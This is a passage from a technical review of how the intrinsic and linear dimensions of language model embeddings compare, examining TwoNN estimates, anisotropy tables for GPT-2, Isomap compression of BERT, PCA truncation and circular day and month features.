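This cloud has a participation ratio of 12, and reaching 99% of the variance takes 693 components. As in Lee and colleagues' results, the participation ratio is below the TwoNN estimate, which is far below the linear dimension. If we widen the cloud to 4,096 dimensions and keep the variance shares the same, the 99% count rises to 3,688, while the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate hardly change. A flat cloud can therefore reproduce the different growth of the linear and intrinsic dimensions.

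Real embeddings need not form such a cloud. Lee and colleagues' figure of 60% to 80% suggests that the variance of their embeddings was less concentrated, and if the ten strong directions held 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise to about 30. The explanation fits some other layers much worse. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, Li and Subramani needed 240 components to capture half the variance of the word vectors. A flat Gaussian cloud with that spectrum should give an estimate far above ten, so if the estimate for those vectors is near ten, the cause must be something the covariance doesn't capture, such as clusters or curvature.

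A direct test would generate Gaussian vectors with the same covariance and sample size as the embeddings and run TwoNN on both sets. If the estimates agreed, the low value would not be evidence of curvature. Researchers could also standardise the coordinates or remove the leading components before estimating the dimension. Published studies of contextual embeddings seem to lack these checks.

The closest evidence comes from comparing layers that differ in anisotropy. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, ran GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts, extending each prompt in 1,000 ways by adding a different token. For every prompt and layer, they measured the anisotropy (the top component's share of the variance) and the intrinsic dimension of the 1,000 resulting vectors. The table gives averages over prompts for some layers.

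| Layer | Top component's share | Intrinsic dimension | Smallest distance between two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 20.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 17.7 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.082 | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 0.090 | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 0.288 | 16.4 | 4.6 |

Between layers 11 and 12, the top component's share of the variance more than triples, but the intrinsic dimension rises slightly. The correlation between the two is −0.10 across all 12 layers and 0.24 without the last layer. The stronger top component therefore did not noticeably lower the estimated dimension, as we would expect if the other 71% of the variance is still spread over many directions. We can infer little from this comparison about embeddings in which a few directions account for nearly all the variance.

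Nikolaou and colleagues correlated each measure with the smallest distance between two vectors, and found correlations of 0.72 for anisotropy and −0.60 for intrinsic dimension. They suggest that more compressed-looking layers keep different inputs further apart. However, distances in GPT-2 tend to grow with depth anyway, so any property that changes with depth will correlate with them. The correlation for anisotropy also depends heavily on the last layer, and falls to 0.45 when calculated from ranks instead of values.

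Their main theorem states that in standard decoders, different prompts almost surely produce different last-token vectors, both before and after training. They also reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's vectors at every position, by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore not evidence that the model has discarded information about its input, since even a one-dimensional curve can pass through any finite number of separate points.

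### Part of speech and degrees of freedom

A probe can predict part of speech from fewer than ten directions, and the embeddings have roughly ten degrees of freedom. These numbers are similar, but they are counts of different things. Suppose the embeddings form 45 compact clusters, one for each part-of-speech tag. The centres lie in a six-dimensional subspace, and within each cluster the points vary in ten other directions. A probe then needs at most six directions to identify the tag. TwoNN estimates an intrinsic dimension of about ten, because a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster.

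In this example, part of speech contributes nothing to the intrinsic dimension, because it doesn't change within a neighbourhood. The probe would still need at most six dimensions whether the points in each cluster varied in two directions or a hundred, and the intrinsic dimension would still be ten if the cluster centres were spread over 20 dimensions. We therefore can't infer either number from the other, and it would be wrong to say that part of speech accounts for six of the ten degrees of freedom.

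The similarity also depends on which numbers we compare. Dependency edges needed 13 to 20 directions in BERT's contextual layers, and Joshi and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimensions from 5 to 38.

The probes for arbitrary word labels in BERT already show that the embeddings do not lie in a flat ten-dimensional subspace. The two numbers would be more closely connected if they did.

### Clusters or curvature

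A large gap between intrinsic and linear dimension doesn't prove that the embeddings lie on a curved surface. A thousand short straight segments scattered in unrelated directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and can span a thousand linear dimensions. Real embeddings partly resemble this example. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Osman and colleagues found that nearly all of a vector's nearest neighbours came from texts ending in the same word, as long as the sample had enough such texts. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the datasets with the most distinct words. Where neighbours share a word, differences between words add to the linear dimension but hardly affect the intrinsic dimension.

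Curvature makes the distance along a surface, r, longer than the straight-line distance, t. For nearby points, Bernas and colleagues use the approximation

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

where κ measures the curvature in the direction of travel. On a circle of radius 1, κ is 1. Two points that are 0.5 apart along that circle are 0.495 apart in a straight line, but two points on opposite sides are 3.14 apart along the circle and only 2 in a straight line. Nearby points therefore reveal little about curvature.

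Isomap, a nonlinear method of reducing dimension, estimates distances along the surface by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest path between points. It then fits a smaller set of coordinates to these distances. Jha and Mihata (2021), in *On Geodesic Distances and Contextual Embedding Compression for Text Classification*, used it to compress BERT's 768 coordinates to 64. They trained a small network on the compressed embeddings to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The CoLA scores are Matthews correlations, for which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the SST-2 scores are accuracies.

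| Input to the network | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 principal components | 0.339 | 0.842 |
| 48 principal components and 16 Isomap coordinates | 0.421 | 0.846 |
| 32 of each | 0.384 | 0.822 |
| 16 principal components and 48 Isomap coordinates | 0.357 | 0.817 |
| 64 Isomap coordinates | 0.332 | 0.814 |
| All 768 BERT coordinates | 0.455 | 0.847 |

If BERT's embeddings lay on a smooth surface with about ten degrees of freedom that Isomap could flatten, 64 Isomap coordinates should preserve nearly all the information in them and clearly beat 64 principal components. Instead, the Isomap coordinates did slightly worse on both tasks. The mixture of principal components and 16 Isomap coordinates did best, which Jha and Mihata attribute to the added information about distances along the surface.

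The improvement on CoLA is large enough to take seriously, although each score is an average of only three runs. On SST-2, the improvement amounts to three or four more of the 872 test sentences classified correctly. The experiment also has no control that uses 16 other nonlinear functions of the embeddings, so it doesn't show that distances along a surface caused the improvement. The poor result for Isomap alone is not strong evidence against curvature, because Isomap works badly when the data form separate clusters or when the surface, like a globe, can't be flattened without distorting distances.

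Removing principal components tests whether embeddings lie close to a flat subspace. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) measured how many of a text's ten nearest neighbours remain after this truncation. For MiniLM-L6, a sentence encoder with 384 coordinates, the average share was 72% with 256 components, 51% with 64 and 38% with 32. For Nomic v1.5, which has 768 coordinates, 256 components preserved only 53%. If these embeddings lay close to a flat subspace with ten or twenty dimensions, 32 components would preserve almost all neighbours. The flat cloud with ten dominant directions would also keep most of its neighbours, so it is not a good model of MiniLM-L6.

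A flat isotropic cloud in 384 dimensions would also lose neighbours when compressed, so the loss isn't evidence of curvature. Part of the loss may come from centring the vectors before compression rather than from removing components. The method compares vectors by cosine, and centring can change which ones are nearest by that measure.

Loganathan and colleagues also found that sentences with a higher local intrinsic dimension lost more neighbours. After they controlled for neighbourhood density, the correlation between dimension and retention was −0.39 in both MiniLM-L6 and GTE-small, another encoder. It shrank to −0.09 and −0.07 when they also controlled for several other properties, including how much of each vector's squared length the remaining components preserved. The estimated intrinsic dimension therefore added little to what the linear measures explained. These results concern vectors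 for whole sentences, not contextual embeddings of single tokens.

The clearest evidence of curvature comes from individual features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. For each circle, as for the tilted circle described earlier, a linear analysis would correctly give two dimensions and an estimate of intrinsic dimension would correctly give one.

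Circles alone cannot explain the gap between the intrinsic and linear dimensions of the whole cloud. If an embedding were the sum of ten independent features, each moving around a circle in its own plane, the cloud would have an intrinsic dimension of ten and a linear dimension of 20. A cloud with ten degrees of freedom could fill a thousand linear dimensions only if its surface turned through many more directions, as the curve with a large m does, or if it consisted of many separate pieces.
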